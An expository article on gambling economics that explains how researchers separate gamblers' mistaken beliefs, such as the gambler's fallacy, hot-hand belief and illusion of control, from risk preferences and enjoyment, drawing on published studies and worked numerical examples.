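# Separating Gamblers' Mistaken Beliefs from Their Risk Preferences

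## What can explain a bet that loses money on average?

Economists and psychologists often infer what people want from what they choose, but this is hard to do with gambling. Lotteries, casinos and bookmakers pay out less than they take in, so their customers lose money as a group, yet they keep coming back. Some may like risk, some may enjoy betting as entertainment, and some may think their chances are better than they are. The same bets often fit all three explanations, which imply different things about what the gambler values. The problem matters for regulating gambling, which is a large business. People in 38 US states wagered $121 billion on sports in 2023, according to Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* A similar problem arises in computer science, where algorithms infer people's goals from their behaviour.

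### Value, utility and belief

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If a $1 ticket returns $16 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise, its expected value is 1/20 × $16, or 80 cents, so the buyer loses 20 cents per ticket on average.

Early students of probability such as Pascal and Fermat measured how attractive a gamble is by its expected value. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes a game that challenged this view. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, then pays the player $1 if that took one toss, $2 if it took two, $4 if it took three, and so on. The expected value is infinite, but few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli each proposed that people judge a gamble by what the money is worth to them, and that a gain of $2,000 need not be worth twice as much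 as a gain of $1,000.

Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. Expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In Machina's example, a person who owns $50,000 and whose utility rises with the logarithm of wealth would value the infinite game at about $9.

The shape of a person's utility curve describes her attitude to risk. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the curve is concave and she is risk-averse, so she prefers a sure $10 to a coin flip between $20 and nothing. If each extra dollar adds more, the curve is convex and she is risk-loving, so she prefers the flip. A risk-neutral person's curve is a straight line, and she ranks gambles by expected value alone.

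The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out a version of expected utility theory that uses subjective probabilities, the chances that a person assigns to events. A mistaken belief is a subjective probability that differs from the true chance, or from what the person's evidence supports.

### One ticket, three buyers

A mistaken belief alone can explain why someone buys the ticket. Suppose the buyer is risk-neutral, cares only about money, and believes her chance of winning is q. The ticket is then worth 16q dollars to her, and she buys it whenever q exceeds 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. The true chance is 5 per cent, so she buys if she overestimates it by more than 1.25 percentage points.

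A risk lover can buy the same ticket without making any error. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so two points on the scale can be set freely. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, give a lost bet a utility of 0 and not betting a utility of 1. The expected utility of buying is then 1/20 times the utility of winning, so winning must have a utility of at least 20 for the ticket to match the 1 she gets by keeping her dollar. If her utility rose in a straight line with money, winning would have a utility of 16, because the winner ends up $16 better off than the loser, while someone who doesn't bet ends up $1 better off. Her utility curve must therefore bend upward enough to put the utility of winning at least 25% above the straight-line value.

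Or the buyer may know the odds, be risk-neutral, and enjoy playing. If choosing the numbers and waiting for the draw are worth at least 20 cents to him, the ticket is worth its price.

If the pleasure comes only with a win, as bragging rights do, it must be worth $4, since the bettor wins one time in twenty. The whole win is then worth 16 + 4 = 20, the same number that the risk lover needed. Snowberg and Wolfers generalize this point by writing the utility of a winning bet as the sum of one part from the money and one part from the thrill. They observe that choices reveal only the total.

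The reasons can also combine. A buyer who thinks her chance of winning is 1/18 values that chance at 89 cents. If she also gets 12 cents' worth of fun from the bet, it is worth more to her than the dollar she pays.

### Friedman and Savage, and the utility of gambling

In a 1948 passage quoted in Starmer's *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (2004), Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage say that economists long assumed that extra money brings less and less satisfaction. On that assumption, nobody who maximises utility would accept even a fair bet. They say that Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the late nineteenth century, kept the assumption and gave up utility maximisation as an account of risky choices.

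Friedman and Savage kept utility maximisation but changed the shape of the utility curve. Schilirò (2017), in *Economics versus psychology. Risk, uncertainty and the expected utility theory*, explains that they began with the fact that the same people buy fire insurance and lottery tickets. These people accept a small certain loss to avoid a small chance of a large one when they buy insurance, and a probable small loss for a small chance of a large gain when they buy a lottery ticket. Friedman and Savage also wanted to explain why people on low incomes buy both, and why lotteries usually offer more than one prize.

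Friedman and Savage's utility curve is concave, then convex, then concave again, as Appelbaum and Katz summarise it in *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*. A person near the top of the lower concave stretch insures his house because a fire would send him down the steep part of the curve. He also buys a lottery ticket because a big prize would carry him up through the convex part. The last concave stretch fits lotteries with several prizes, since a person whose curve stayed convex would prefer a single prize containing all the money.

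This account leaves no room for false beliefs. Friedman and Savage claimed that people behave as though they calculated expected utilities and "as if they knew the odds", and they held that accurate prediction was the only test of the claim. That test may be enough for predicting ticket sales, but not for inferring a buyer's preferences from her purchase, because the inference depends entirely on the assumption about the odds. If we assume she believes her chance of winning is 1/20, she must love risk or enjoy playing, but she need do neither if we allow that she might believe it is higher.

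A curve that bends enough to explain buying a $1 ticket can also imply odd choices at higher stakes. Suppose a buyer's love of risk is equally strong at every level of wealth, which makes the curve exponential, and just strong enough to give winning a utility of 20. That buyer would pay about $976 for a coin flip that returns $1,000 or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a corresponding theorem about risk aversion by the economist Matthew Rabin. If an expected-utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Friedman and Savage's curve avoids this problem because it is convex only over a limited range of wealth, but that range must then lie in the right place for every ticket buyer, rich or poor.

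Enjoyment of gambling avoids this difficulty, since enjoyment worth 20 cents can decide a $1 purchase but hardly matters to a $1,000 one. In *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) find earlier discussions of this idea in Marshall, who disapproved of the pleasure and thought it bred a "restless, feverish character", and in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who developed the modern form of expected utility theory in the 1940s, doubted that it could include a utility of gambling without contradiction. In 1993 the economist John Conlisk surveyed the evidence and offered a model in which buying a bet can itself bring some utility. When a small bonus of this kind is added to an ordinary concave utility curve, the same person can insure a house and play the lottery without the curve having a convex section.

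The trouble is that enjoyment can explain too much. Diecidue and colleagues write the idea as an inequality, in which a person prefers a sure outcome x to a gamble P when

W(x) ≥ W(P) − C(x, P).

W is the value that ordinary theory gives each option, and C is the cost of gambling, which is negative for people who like it. If C can take any value for any pair of options, the model fits every possible set of choices, even circular ones, and so predicts nothing. Restricting C makes the model testable but also makes it violate very basic rules of rational choice. For example, suppose every gamble gets a fixed bonus of 20 cents, and a player can choose between a sure $10 and a coin flip that pays either $10 or $9.90. The flip averages $9.95, and the bonus raises its value to $10.15, so the player takes it even though it can never pay more than the sure $10.

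Whether he is being irrational depends on whether the fun counts as part of what he gets. If it does, the flip gives him something that the sure $10 lacks. Some decision theorists similarly include regret in the description of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the standing worry that if outcomes are described in enough detail, the rules of rational choice may rule nothing out.

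A fourth possibility is probability weighting, where the buyer knows the chance is 1/20 but gives it a weight above 1/16 when she decides. Snowberg and Wolfers class such weights as misperceptions, though they grant that the weights can express a preference between kinds of gamble. Some philosophers defend a version of probability weighting as a rational attitude to risk.

### Why more ticket sales do not settle the matter

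Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same data, so those data can't show which is correct. The sale of one ticket is not enough to distinguish a buyer's mistaken beliefs from their risk preferences, and sales of a wider range of tickets may not be enough either.

Suppose a shop sells many kinds of $1 ticket, each with a different true chance of winning, p, and each paying the smallest return, R, at which customers will buy it. The customers may be risk-neutral and believe that the chance is 1/R, or they may know the true chance and give the win a utility of 1/p. If a ticket with a true chance of 1/100 sells at a return of $60, for example, customers may believe that the chance is 1/60, or they may give the win a utility of 100 where a risk-neutral customer would give it 60. Each new kind of ticket adds one observation, but it also adds one free number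 to each explanation, so both still fit. Snowberg and Wolfers show that simple bets on a horse to win have this structure. Unless one assumes a particular shape for the utility curve or for the errors, risk love and misperception explain the odds equally well, which is why they went on to examine bets on combinations of horses.

This is consistent with a theorem that Savage published in 1954. The theorem shows that if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function and, up to the choice of zero and unit, a single utility function. But it starts from her ranking of every gamble that the theory allows, and ticket sales reveal only a very small part of that ranking.

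### What the difference changes

Three buyers are willing to pay $1 for the ticket for different reasons: one mistakenly puts the chance of winning at 1/15, one is a risk lover with the exponential curve described above, and one gets 25 cents' worth of fun from each play. Their choices differ when someone tells them the true odds or offers them another gamble, so those choices can reveal why each one was willing to buy.

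| Buyer | Learns that the chance is 1/20 | Is offered a $10 ticket that returns $160, at the same chance | Is offered $16 on heads for $8.10, with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken about the chance | Stops buying | Buys | Refuses |
| Risk lover | Goes on buying | Buys | Buys |
| Enjoys playing | Goes on buying | Refuses | Buys |

The larger ticket loses $2 on average, so someone who gets only 25 cents' worth of fun from it would decline. The mistaken buyer still expects a profit, and the risk lover likes the higher stakes. Nearly everyone knows a coin's chance of heads, so the mistaken buyer sees that the coin bet loses 10 cents on average and declines it.

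A higher price also affects the three buyers differently. At $1.20, the mistaken buyer must believe the chance of winning is above 7.5 per cent, a modest increase from 6.25 per cent at $1. The player's enjoyment must double, from 20 cents to 40. The risk lover must value the win at 1.5 times what the straight line would give, up from 1.25 times. A price rise on its own is still a weak test, because each reason varies in strength from person to person, and a customer who leaves at $1.20 may have had a weak form of any of them.

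The table's assumptions may not hold for real gamblers. The fun of gambling may grow with the stake. It may also depend on hope, in which case learning the true odds ruins the fun and the player stops buying, just as a mistaken buyer would. And a mistaken buyer may not believe the true odds when she is told them.

Chegere, Falco and colleagues (2025), in *The Magic of the Game*, offered regular sports bettors in Tanzanian cities both sports bets and draws of balls from an urn, at identical odds. The bettors' certainty equivalent, the sure sum a person values as much as the gamble, was higher for the sports bets. They also mistakenly thought the sports bets were likelier to win. A taste for risk alone cannot explain the higher valuation, because both gambles carried the same risk. Enjoyment of sport could explain it, but does not by itself explain why the bettors thought those bets likelier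 to win.

The buyers also differ in whether the ticket serves their own aims. The mistaken buyer wants money, but she loses an average of $20 on every hundred tickets and would buy none if she knew the odds. The risk lover and the player get what they want from the ticket, and a rule that stopped them from buying would take that away.

Public argument about sports betting is also about whether bettors misjudge their chances or bet for entertainment. Brown and colleagues contrast two statements. The National Council on Problem Gambling describes high-risk bettors as people who believe that sports gambling is more skill than luck. A research director of the industry's trade body, the American Gaming Association, calls betting an entertainment option and denies that customers see it as an investment. Stanford IFDM's *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026), a policy brief on the same research, weighs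 the entertainment against two sources of harm, overoptimism and problems of self-control. A person with poor self-control may bet more than she wants to even if she knows the odds perfectly well.

Asking gamblers why they bet does not divide them into clear groups. In Sacred Heart University's *2026 Nationwide Sports Gambling Poll Report* (2026), 68.4 per cent of American bettors gave winning money as a key motive and 62.7 per cent gave entertainment, so at least 31 per cent gave both. Wanting to win money also does not show that a gambler is wrong about the chances, because a well-informed risk lover wants to win money too.

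## How do beliefs about streaks change what gamblers bet?

Many gamblers hold mistaken beliefs about streaks. One is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one outcome in independent trials, the other outcome is more likely. A roulette player who has seen five reds and thinks black is "due" commits this fallacy, because the next spin does not depend on the last five. The hot-hand belief is that a run of successes makes another success more likely. It is a fallacy only where the trials are independent, as they are in roulette but may not be in basketball.

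Either belief can make a losing bet look profitable. *Biases in casino betting* (Sundali and Croson, 2006) points out that one person can hold both, since the gambler's fallacy is usually about the wheel and the hot hand about the player.

### How one error can produce both beliefs

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced the gambler's fallacy to an intuition they called the law of small numbers. People expect even a short sequence to resemble the process that produced it, so they expect about half of any few coin flips to be heads. Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, report that people tend to regard a sequence as random when it switches between heads and tails about 60 per cent of the time, whereas a fair coin switches 50 per cent of the time. Using sequences that people made up in an earlier experiment, Rabin and Vayanos estimate that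 those people put the chance of a fourth head after three heads at 30 per cent.

Matthew Rabin modeled belief in the "law of small numbers" in 2002. In his model, someone draws balls from an urn and puts each one back, so the draws are independent, but a believer thinks the balls go back only after every second draw. Suppose the urn holds three red and three black balls. If the first ball drawn is red, the believer thinks two red and three black balls are left, and puts the chance of drawing black next at 3/5 instead of the true 1/2. Before the third draw, he thinks the urn is full again.

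The same error can produce a hot-hand belief when the believer doesn't know what is in the urn. Suppose the balls stand for a fund manager's good and bad years, and every manager really has an even chance of a good year. The believer puts such a manager's chance of two good years in a row at 1/2 × 2/5, or 20 per cent. In fact 25 per cent of managers have two good years in a row, so he needs an explanation for the extra streaks.

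He can find one by supposing that managers differ. Say he comes to think that 10 managers in 16 have three good and three bad balls, 3 in 16 are stars with five good and one bad, and 3 in 16 are duds with one good and five bad. He then expects two good years in a row with probability

10/16 × 1/5 + 3/16 × (5/6 × 4/5) + 3/16 × 0 = 25 per cent,

which is what he sees. Half of that total comes from the stars, so he thinks a manager with two good years is as likely as not to be one. He puts the chance of a third good year at 1/2 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2, or two in three, when it is really one in two.

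Rabin and Vayanos build a more general model, in which each result s is the sum of ability θ and luck ε:

s<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>, where θ<sub>t</sub> = ρθ<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − ρ)(μ + η<sub>t</sub>).

Here ρ measures how long ability lasts, μ is its long-run average, and η is a random change. Luck is independent from one period to the next, but the observer thinks that it reverses:

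ε<sub>t</sub> = ω<sub>t</sub> − α(ε<sub>t−1</sub> + δε<sub>t−2</sub> + δ²ε<sub>t−3</sub> + …).

The parameter α is the strength of the fallacy, δ sets how quickly older luck stops mattering, and ω is the part of luck that the gambler accepts as random. He makes no other errors in reasoning.

Suppose ability never changes. An observer who considers it possible that each period brings a new manager comes to believe this and forecasts correctly, because he expects luck to reverse only within one manager's record. But an observer who knows that managers stay longer comes to believe, wrongly, that they differ in ability. He expects a short streak to reverse. Each time it continues instead, he grows more confident that the manager is unusual, so he expects a long streak to last.

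The model implies that people will expect reversals when they are sure of the odds, but may come to expect streaks when they are unsure. Noor and Payró (2026), in *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers*, describe this as the usual way of reconciling the two beliefs, and say they know of no evidence of a hot-hand effect in coin tossing.

In one alternative to Rabin's model, a person expects the share of heads in the whole sequence to move back towards the coin's true rate. For example, she might picture an urn that starts with one ball marked heads and one marked tails, where each draw adds a ball of the opposite kind. After three heads the urn holds one heads ball and four tails balls, so she thinks the chance of a fourth head is 1/5. She never rules out the coin's true rate, however many tosses she sees, whereas the person in Rabin's model can become confident of a wrong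 rate.

Models of the gambler's fallacy can also predict different bets, depending on how many past flips the gambler considers. After six tails and then two heads, a gambler who considers the whole sequence expects heads, while one who considers only the last few flips expects tails. An observer who doesn't know which flips the gambler considers could mistake a bet on heads for a belief that the streak of heads will continue.

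### What a bet on black reveals

An American roulette wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black and 2 green. A $1 bet on red or black wins $1 with probability 18/38, or 47.4 per cent, and loses 5.3 cents on average. For a risk-neutral person who gets no fun from playing, a bet on black makes sense only if she thinks its chance of winning is above 50 per cent.

The gambler's fallacy can easily make her expect a profit. If she thinks 60 per cent of coloured results switch colour, she puts the chance of black after a red at 0.6 × 36/38, or 56.8 per cent. She then expects to make almost 14 cents on each dollar she bets on black, so she could play all night without any love of risk.

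Sundali and Croson studied 18 hours of security video of roulette at a casino in Reno, Nevada, which showed 139 gamblers and 904 spins. Noor and Payró report that in the pair's companion analysis of the colour bets, more than 65 per cent of players bet against a colour that had come up five times in a row. A taste for risk can't explain that choice, because red and black carry the same risk and pay the same. Boredom with one colour doesn't fully explain it either, because Sundali and Croson cite an experiment in which Gal and Baron asked people how they would maximise their earnings and got answers based on the gambler's fallacy.

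But a player's choice of colour doesn't show how strongly she believes that colour is due. Once she has decided to bet, she is no worse off picking black than red, so she may pick black because she is sure it is due, because she thinks it very slightly more likely, or out of habit. Rabin and Vayanos make the same criticism of laboratory studies that record only which side of a coin people predict, since someone who correctly believes the chances are even could predict either side.

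The table shows four risk-neutral players who all bet $1 on black after a run of reds.

| Believed chance of black | Expected result of the bet | Enjoyment needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 47.4 per cent (correct) | Loses 5.3 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 49 per cent | Loses 2 cents | 2 cents |
| 50 per cent | Breaks even | None |
| 56.8 per cent | Gains 13.7 cents | None |

An economist who assumed that all four players knew the odds would conclude that each got at least 5.3 cents' worth of enjoyment from the bet. That conclusion is right only for the first player. The second player has a mistaken belief, but it isn't strong enough on its own to explain why she plays, so she must also enjoy the game or like risk.

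The decision to play at all is more informative about a gambler's beliefs. If someone watches the wheel and bets only after long runs, the run has probably changed her mind about whether the bet is worth making. Choices between a bet and a sure payment are informative for the same reason. Rabin and Vayanos cite a coin-flip experiment by Gold and Hester that used such choices and found evidence of the gambler's fallacy.

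The gambler's fallacy also appears outside gambling. Noor and Payró describe a field experiment in which loan officers were more likely to reject an application if they had just accepted one. The experimenters estimated that this tendency caused errors in up to 9 per cent of decisions in some versions of the experiment.

### Which numbers people choose

Roulette players can also bet on single numbers, which pay 35 to 1. Sundali and Croson tested whether each player became more or less likely to bet on a number after it had come up. They controlled for players' favourite numbers and for the habit of leaving a winning chip in place.

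Of the 93 players whom one version of the analysis could classify, 48 leaned towards avoiding numbers that had come up and 45 leaned towards following them. The tendency was statistically significant for 39 players, when chance alone would produce about five. These opposite habits would partly cancel out in a casino-wide average. Rao and Hastie (2023) likewise say in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* that the gambler's fallacy reliably occurs in a subset of observers.

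Betting on a hot number would be sensible if the wheel might be faulty, but the tapes showed no sign of that. The most frequent number came up on 3.7 per cent of the 904 spins and the least frequent on 1.7 per cent, against an expected 2.6 per cent, which is ordinary variation for that many spins. Sundali and Croson also note that players may bet on a recent winner simply because it comes to mind. Every number has the same chance and the same payout, so choosing this way doesn't increase their expected losses.

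In a pari-mutuel lottery, the choice of number affects the expected winnings, because everyone who picked the winning number shares the money. An unpopular number is as likely to win as any other and pays each winner more. In a 1994 study of such a lottery in New Jersey, Dek Terrell found that people avoided numbers that had won recently. The few numbers that won again within a week paid about a third more than the average winning number. Rabin and Vayanos call avoiding these numbers a strict mistake, because bettors give up a larger prize at the same odds.

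A love of risk doesn't explain this mistake, because a risk lover also wants the larger prize. But a player who doesn't realise that other people avoid recent winners may think that all numbers pay the same. She would then see no more reason to prefer one number to another than to prefer red to black in roulette, so even a slight feeling that a number has "had its turn" could decide her choice. Her choice of number also doesn't explain why she plays at all. The lottery paid out only about half of what it took in, so even bets on the neglected numbers lost about 30 cents on the dollar.

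*Predicting Lotto Numbers* (2016), by Sigrid Suetens, Claus Galbo-Jørgensen and Jean-Robert Tyran, followed individual lotto players in Denmark from week to week. Most players chose the same numbers every time. Those who changed tended to bet less on numbers drawn the week before, and more on numbers drawn often in recent weeks. Rabin and Vayanos's model predicts this combination, since it has people expecting short streaks to end and long ones to continue. The result also suggests that some people expect streaks even from a machine that draws numbers at random.

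### Bigger bets after wins and losses

Beliefs about streaks can also change how much gamblers bet. A player who thinks she is hot should bet more after a win. A player who thinks she has a limited stock of luck should bet less after a win and more after a loss.

In Reno, 62 players bet on more numbers after winning than after losing, and 32 did the reverse. Sundali and Croson counted numbers because they could not see how many chips players put on each one. The two kinds of streak belief often occurred in the same players. Of the 52 players who fitted the hot-hand pattern and could be classified on both beliefs, 42 also tended to avoid numbers that had come up. Sundali and Croson suggest that these players thought they were skilled at working out which number was due, and took a win as proof of that skill.

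But a player may also bet more after winning because she has more money, or because she treats her winnings as the casino's money and minds losing them less (the house-money effect). Sundali and Croson reply that neither explains why players differ so much, or why those who bet more after winning also tend to avoid particular numbers. The differences between players are weak evidence for beliefs, because people may also differ in how they feel about money they have just won. The link between the two patterns is better evidence, since having more money gives a player no reason to avoid particular numbers.

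Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2014), in *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'*, measured confidence and betting in separate laboratory experiments. Students in Cambridge predicted red or black over 90 spins of a simulated wheel with no green pockets. In two experiments, each with 40 students, participants rated their confidence in every prediction. In another, 39 students bet between 10 and 90 pence on every prediction at fair odds.

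All three groups showed the gambler's fallacy. With each extra spin in a run of one colour, the odds that a student would predict that colour again fell by about a quarter. The students who bet were also most likely to place a large bet when they bet against a long run, which suggests they were acting on a belief and not just choosing between colours they thought equally likely.

Losing streaks had a different effect. Each additional loss raised the odds of an above-average bet by 32 per cent, but the length of a losing streak had no reliable effect on confidence. If the students had bet more because they thought a win was due, their confidence should have risen too. Studer and colleagues conclude that the students were chasing their losses, and explain this with Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to seek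 risk when they are behind. Someone who is £2 down may like a £2 bet because a win could bring them back to even.

The economist Alex Imas found that people stopped taking extra risks after losing if they had to hand over the money. This fits prospect theory, because paying may close the mental account for that loss and reset the reference point. A belief that a win is due can't easily explain the finding, since handing over money doesn't change the next bet's chances.

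The comparison is limited because different students gave the ratings and placed the bets, and careless ratings carried no penalty. The researchers also excluded the 28 per cent of the betting group who always chose the same colour or the same stake. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, Ayton and Fischer found that confidence rose during winning streaks and fell during losing ones.

The students were more confident after a correct guess than after a wrong one, even in the experiment where a correct guess won no money and only avoided a 10 pence loss. A longer streak made no further difference.

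Records from betting companies cover many more people but contain no confidence ratings. Gainsbury, Heirene and colleagues (2025), in *Socioeconomic Status and Risk-Taking Anomalies*, followed 4,120 customers of an Australian online sportsbook for a year. Customers were more likely to bet after a week with either a net win or a net loss, but they staked more after a winning week and less after a losing one.

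The fall in stakes after losses appeared only when the researchers controlled for how much each person had bet the week before. Heavy bettors tend to lose more money and to bet heavily again the next week, which can look like loss chasing. Only people from poorer neighbourhoods cut their stakes significantly after losses. They may have had less left to bet, so their smaller stakes aren't evidence that they had become more pessimistic or more averse to risk.

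*Wins, Windfalls and Willpower* (2026), a larger Australian study by Kristle Romero Cortés, Sally Gainsbury and three co-authors, tested whether extra money explains bigger bets. It analysed a year of records from nearly 25,000 online sports bettors. Stakes were 41.1 per cent higher on days after a win, according to Edelstein (2026) in *Study: Win Or Lose, Sports Bettors Keep Coming Back For More*. After losing days, bettors chose longer odds but did not raise their stakes. The researchers think bettors see recent gains "as disposable", according to the GamblingHarm.org article *House-Money Effect In Sports Gambling Raises Risks, Study Finds*.

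The researchers compared wins with another source of cash, Australia's annual tax refunds. Edelstein reports that refunds did not lead more people to bet or push bettors towards longer odds. But refunds did raise the average bet among customers whom the companies' algorithms had already marked as at risk. So having more cash is probably not the main reason most bettors stake more after a win.

That leaves both the house-money effect and the hot-hand belief as possible explanations. People may treat a tax refund as income and a win as money to play with. A win, unlike a refund, may also seem to show that the bettor is good at picking winners. Because sports betting can involve some skill, becoming a little more confident after a win isn't necessarily a mistake.

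### When the streak is real

Gamblers can have real winning streaks without being lucky or skilled. In *Carry on winning* (2014), Juemin Xu and Nigel Harvey analysed 565,915 sports bets by 776 online gamblers. Gamblers were more likely to win after winning and to lose after losing, apparently because they moved to safer odds after wins and riskier odds after losses. A winner could therefore be right to expect her next bet to succeed, but safer bets pay less, so her streak didn't mean she had found a way to make money. Combining different gamblers' bets can add to the pattern, because people who always back favourites have more long winning streaks than those who back outsiders.

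Xu and Harvey concluded that the gamblers committed the gambler's fallacy by expecting their luck to turn. But winners may instead have chosen safer bets to protect their gains, and losers may have chosen long odds because a single win could recover all their losses. The later Australian study also found that gamblers chose longer odds after losses, which Edelstein describes as an attempt to get even. The odds people choose are consistent with both a mistaken belief about luck and a change in how much risk they want.

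In sport, one success may also make the next more likely. The best-known evidence that this "hot hand" is a fallacy came from Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky, who reported in 1985 that basketball players were hardly more likely to score after a run of hits than after a run of misses. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo identified a statistical error in this comparison.

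Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show the error. For each of the eight possible sequences, we can calculate what share of the flips right after a head are also heads.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT, TTH | None | – |
| THT, HTT, HTH | One tail | 0 |
| THH | One head | 1 |
| HHT | One head, one tail | 1/2 |
| HHH | Two heads | 1 |

For three flips of a fair coin, six of the possible sequences have at least one flip that follows a head. The share of those flips that land heads, averaged across the six sequences, is 2.5/6, or about 42 per cent. Pooling the flips instead gives four heads out of eight, or 50 per cent. The average across sequences is too low because it gives HHH, which has two heads that follow a head, no more weight than HTT, which has only one flip that follows a head, a tail.

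The basketball study averaged across players in the same way. For someone who makes half of 100 shots by chance, the expected share of hits is about 46 per cent after three hits in a row and about 54 per cent after three misses. Players who did equally well after both were therefore doing better after hits than chance predicts. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the players' advantage after three hits was more than ten percentage points.

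The same arithmetic could mislead a careful gambler. If she recorded the share of reds that were followed by another red each evening, and then averaged those shares across evenings, the result would tend to be lower than the true probability of red. Her records would seem to support the gambler's fallacy even if the wheel was fair.

The correction does not show that fans judge the hot hand accurately, since they may still overestimate it. Rabin and Vayanos cite a 1989 study by Colin Camerer, which found a small hot-hand bias in basketball betting markets: the odds overstated the chances of teams on winning streaks. Someone who bets on such a team may be right that it is more likely than usual to win, but still lose money on average because the odds assume a larger increase than the real one.

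## Do gamblers think they control chance, or do they like choosing?

Craps players throw their own dice and many lottery players pick their own numbers, though neither changes the chance of winning. These players may have an illusion of control, the mistaken belief that they have more influence than they do over an outcome that is partly or wholly due to chance. Or they may know the odds and simply have a preference for choosing.

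The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe its best-known experiment. Office workers each paid $1 for a lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Langer let 27 of them choose a card and gave the other 26 a card that matched a chooser's. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. On average, the choosers asked for $8.67 and the others $1.96.

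Langer inferred that the choosers thought they were likelier to win. She defined the illusion of control as an expectation of success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She argued that games of chance often share features with games of skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity and active involvement, and that these features make people too confident.

In another of Langer's experiments, some participants learned their ticket's three numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange each ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned the numbers slowly, 64 per cent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

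### What a high asking price can mean

Suppose a ticket has a 1 in 50 chance of winning $50, so its expected value is $1. An owner who asks $3 for it may think her chance is 3 in 50. Or she may know the odds but want an extra $2 for giving up a ticket she picked herself.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, suggest two reasons why people might ask for more money for a lottery ticket they chose, even if they don't think it is more likely to win. Langer's choosers could pick a football player they liked, and they may have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had chosen and it then won. Clark and Wohl add that people may value a win more if they feel they brought it about, and they also mention the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. Ownership alone can't explain why Langer's choosers asked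 for more than people with assigned tickets, since both groups owned their tickets, but it may explain why even the assigned group asked for almost twice what they had paid.

If the office workers were risk-neutral and cared only about money, the choosers must have thought their tickets were about 4.4 times as likely to win as the other group thought theirs were. Their belief could have been less extreme if liking or regret made up part of the price.

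Changing the prize would separate some of these explanations. If the prize doubled to $100, an owner who believes her chance is 3 in 50 would ask $6, while an owner who wants an extra $2 for a favourite card would ask $4. But the regret of selling a winning ticket probably grows with the prize, so an owner who fears regret could still look like one with a false belief.

In a better experiment, researchers keep the true odds fixed and randomly decide who chooses the ticket or rolls the dice. They ask people how likely they are to win, record how much they bet, and charge some of them to choose or roll.

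| Reason for wanting control | Stated chance of winning | Amount bet | Pays for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it improves the odds | Higher with control | Usually higher with control | If the expected gain exceeds the fee |
| Likes choosing or rolling | Same | Same, unless the pleasure grows with the stake | If the pleasure is worth more than the fee |
| Would regret giving up a chosen ticket | Same | Same | No |

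Willingness to pay is therefore not enough to reveal an illusion, because someone who enjoys rolling dice might also pay to do it.

### Paying to roll the die

Charness and Gneezy (2010), in *Portfolio Choice and Risk Attitudes*, tested whether students in California and Chicago would pay for control. Each student had 100 points, worth $10, and decided how many to invest. The student then picked three numbers on a six-sided die. If one of them came up, the investment paid 2.5 times its value; otherwise the student lost it. The experimenters carried out the decisions of one in ten students for real money.

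When students could choose for free who rolled the die, 25 of 37 wanted to roll it themselves. When rolling it themselves cost 5 points, only 2 of 22 wanted to. Students also invested about the same share of their points on average whether they had to roll the die (70.5 per cent) or the experimenter rolled it (70.6 per cent).

A fairly small illusion of control would have justified the fee. A risk-neutral student who invested 70 points would receive 175 if she won, so it was worth paying 5 points to roll the die herself if she thought that doing so raised her chance of winning from 50 to 53 per cent. Most students evidently did not believe this, and did not enjoy rolling enough to pay 50 cents for it. Their preference for rolling when it was free may have been as slight as a roulette player's preference for black over red. However, all the students picked their own numbers, so the experiment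 tested the effect of rolling the die, not of choosing the numbers.

Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *Click'n'Roll*, tested control over both the dice and the gamble. They recruited 331 people, mainly students, in Jena, Germany. Each participant saw 100 boxes and decided how many to collect, at 10 euro cents a box. One box contained a "bomb" that would wipe out the participant's earnings. Two dice, rolled after the decision, determined which box held the bomb.

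Someone who collects k boxes wins 0.1k euros with probability (100 − k)/100. The expected payoff is highest at 50 boxes, so a risk-neutral person who knows the odds should collect 50. A person who thinks she can steer the dice away from her boxes might collect more. In the standard version, the computer collected one box per second until the participant stopped it, and the experimenter rolled the dice. Other participants rolled the dice themselves, with or without extra time to practise, or clicked to collect each box.

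| Version | Participants | Average boxes collected | Average stated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86 | 49.2 | 51.8% |
| Participant rolls | 93 | 50.3 | 50.6% |
| Participant rolls, with extra practice | 62 | 49.2 | 51.1% |
| Participant clicks for each box | 90 | 47.1 | 51.1% |

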